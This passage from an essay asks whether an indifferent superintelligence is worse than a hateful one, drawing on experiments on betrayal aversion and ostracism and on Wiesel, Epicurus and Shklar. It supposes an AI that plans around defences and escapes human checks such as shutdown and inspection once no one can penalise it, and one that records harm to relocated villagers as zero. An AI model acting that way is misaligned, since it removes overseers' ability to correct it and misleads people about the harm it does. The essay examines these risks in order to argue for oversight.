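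With so few participants, the experiment may have exaggerated the difference. Gray published a related experiment in 2012 that added a group who believed their partner was shocking them to help them win money. This group reported less pain than those who thought the shocks were malicious and those who thought they were accidental. This supports the idea that another person's motives affect how much pain we feel. But neither experiment included a partner who wanted something else and knew that getting it would shock the participant, so they don't show whether disregard feels more like malice or an accident.

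An economics experiment comes closer. In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Iris Bohnet and colleagues offered people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States a choice between a safe payment of 10 and a gamble that would pay them 15 or 8. Chance decided the result for some participants, while for others it was decided by a second player, who could take 15 and leave them 15, or take 22 and leave them 8.

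If p is the probability of getting 15, the gamble is worth the same as the safe payment on average when

15p + 8(1 − p) = 10,

which gives p = 2/7, or about 29%. The researchers asked participants for the lowest probability at which they would accept the gamble. People generally wanted better odds when another person would decide. In an earlier American experiment with the same payments, by Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, the average was about 54% when a person decided and 32% when chance decided for both players.

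The second player in this game is a fairly good example of disregard. He wants an extra 7 for himself and knows that it will come from you, but he doesn't want you to lose money. People seem to dislike risking this more than they dislike risking an equal loss from bad luck. However, he also betrays someone who trusted him, and the ants never trusted the road crew. Later results are mixed. In 2012 Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning reported that when the odds were poor, people were more willing to bet on a stranger than on a lottery with the same odds.

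Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson studied how people react to a machine's indifference in *How Low Can You Go?* (2004). Participants played Cyberball, a computer game of catch in which the other players stopped throwing to some of them after a few throws. The researchers told some participants that they were playing with humans and others that they were playing with a computer. Those who stopped getting the ball reported less belonging, control, self-esteem and meaning in life, by about as much in one group as in the other. In a second experiment, this happened even when participants knew that the other players were following a script.

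Each of these experiments involved fewer than a hundred students. Researchers have replicated the basic Cyberball result many times, and in a 2015 analysis of 120 studies with nearly 12,000 participants, Chris Hartgerink and colleagues found a large average effect. Most of those studies tested exclusion by supposed humans, so they support the finding about computers less strongly.

If the finding is right, we should be cautious about using feelings as evidence of an insult. The players felt snubbed even though the program wasn't snubbing anyone and they had been told so. People who lived beside an indifferent superintelligence might similarly feel insulted whether or not it was capable of insulting them.

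Jane O'Reilly and colleagues compared being ignored with being harassed in *Is Negative Attention Better Than No Attention?* (2015), a set of workplace studies. People judged ignoring a colleague to be less harmful and more acceptable than harassing one. But in surveys of employees, being ignored was more common than harassment and more strongly linked to poor well-being and a weak sense of belonging. At a Canadian university, staff who said their colleagues ignored them were more likely to have left three years later. These are correlations, and unhappy employees may be quicker to notice being ignored.

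The experiments suggest that people care about the attitude behind a harm as well as its size, as Strawson thought, but we can't infer from this evidence how much the attitude would matter if the harm were death. The participants lost a few dollars or five minutes of a dull game, and the office workers needed their colleagues' company. A family about to lose their farm to a factory will probably care much more about the farm than about whether the AI noticed them.

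### Whether it is worse to be hated or ignored

Elie Wiesel, a writer who survived Auschwitz and Buchenwald, thought that indifference was worse than hatred. In *The Perils of Indifference*, a speech at the White House in April 1999, he said that anger can at least be creative, because it can lead people to write poems or fight injustice. He said that hatred can lead its victims to denounce it and fight back, but indifference helps only the aggressor. He recalled that some of the prisoners felt it was worse for God to abandon them than to punish them, and would have preferred an unjust God to an indifferent one.

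The ancient philosopher Epicurus, by contrast, thought that the gods were perfectly happy and didn't concern themselves with human beings, and that people who understood this could stop fearing them. A god who doesn't care what you do won't punish you for it. Similarly, the hill peoples in Scott's history did better when the valley kings forgot about them, and most of us would rather a powerful criminal had never heard of us.

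Wiesel and Epicurus were thinking of people in different situations. The prisoners in the camps already had an enemy killing them and needed help from people who could have given it. The indifference Wiesel condemned was mostly that of bystanders, which Shklar would call passive injustice. Epicurus's gods live far away and use nothing that humans need, so their indifference doesn't take anything from anyone.

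An indifferent superintelligence could leave people unharmed or let them die. If it took its machines to another star system and never came back, people could run their own lives as well as before, and a superintelligence that hated them would certainly be worse. If it controlled everything they needed to live and ignored them, they would die. A hostile one might keep them alive to enjoy their suffering, though it is far from obvious that this would be better.

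Wiesel's claim that hatred can be fought also assumes that the two sides aren't too unequal. People would have little chance of fighting back against a superintelligence that hated them.

### Three kinds of remedy

People deal with hazards by avoiding them or building defences, and with masters by limiting their power and gaining ways to contest its use. Disregard calls instead for a duty to find out who will be affected and to take them into account.

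A simple model shows how these remedies work. Suppose a builder can go through a village or take a detour that costs her c. Going through does the villagers harm of size H, to which she gives weight w. There is a probability q that somebody will make her pay a penalty F. She will take the detour if

wH + qF > c.

With w = 0 and c = 10, the builder will change her route to avoid a fine of 100 only if she thinks she is more than 10% likely to pay it. The villagers can reduce H by moving away, but this won't change her route if she is indifferent to them. Courts and inspectors influence her by raising q and F. Getting her to care about the villagers raises w.

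Keeping away from a superintelligence would work only if there were places it didn't want or couldn't reach. Defences would be even less reliable. A levee protects a village because the river doesn't plan a way around it and has no use for its stones. An AI that wanted the land would plan around any wall, and might want the wall's materials too. These measures could still save lives if the AI had modest goals or were much less capable than the one in the anthill analogy.

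Shklar's own answer to rulers who abuse power was to limit it. Hall (2023), in *Complacent and Conservative*, explains that she wanted to keep dividing political power and to have voluntary associations that could hold the powerful in check. This could work while an AI still depended on people. They could refuse to let any one company or system control too much, keep the ability to switch the AI off, and give outsiders the right to inspect it. In the model, these measures would keep q well above zero. Once nobody could make the AI pay a penalty, q would be zero and the size of the fine, F, would no longer matter.

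A legal duty to take people into account would fail at the same moment, because it also needs someone to enforce it. The withdrawal of the "harm" definition shows that such duties can disappear even among humans when the people in charge change their minds.

The duty could last longer if it were part of the AI's goals. Unlike distance or checks, it would then affect what the AI did even when nobody could stop it. But the AI's makers would have to get it right before they lost control, and a small positive weight might not be enough. In the model, a builder who would lose 10 by taking a detour will still drive through a village and harm it by 50 if her weight w is below 0.2.

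A weight also leaves the AI to decide what counts as harm. It might move the villagers to excellent flats in another valley and record H as zero, without learning that they had buried their parents in the valley they left. Shklar thought that political decisions about injustice should give the victims' voices full weight, since other people are quick to see misfortune rather than injustice. An AI that followed her advice would have to ask people what they stood to lose before it built anything, and be willing to change its plans in response.
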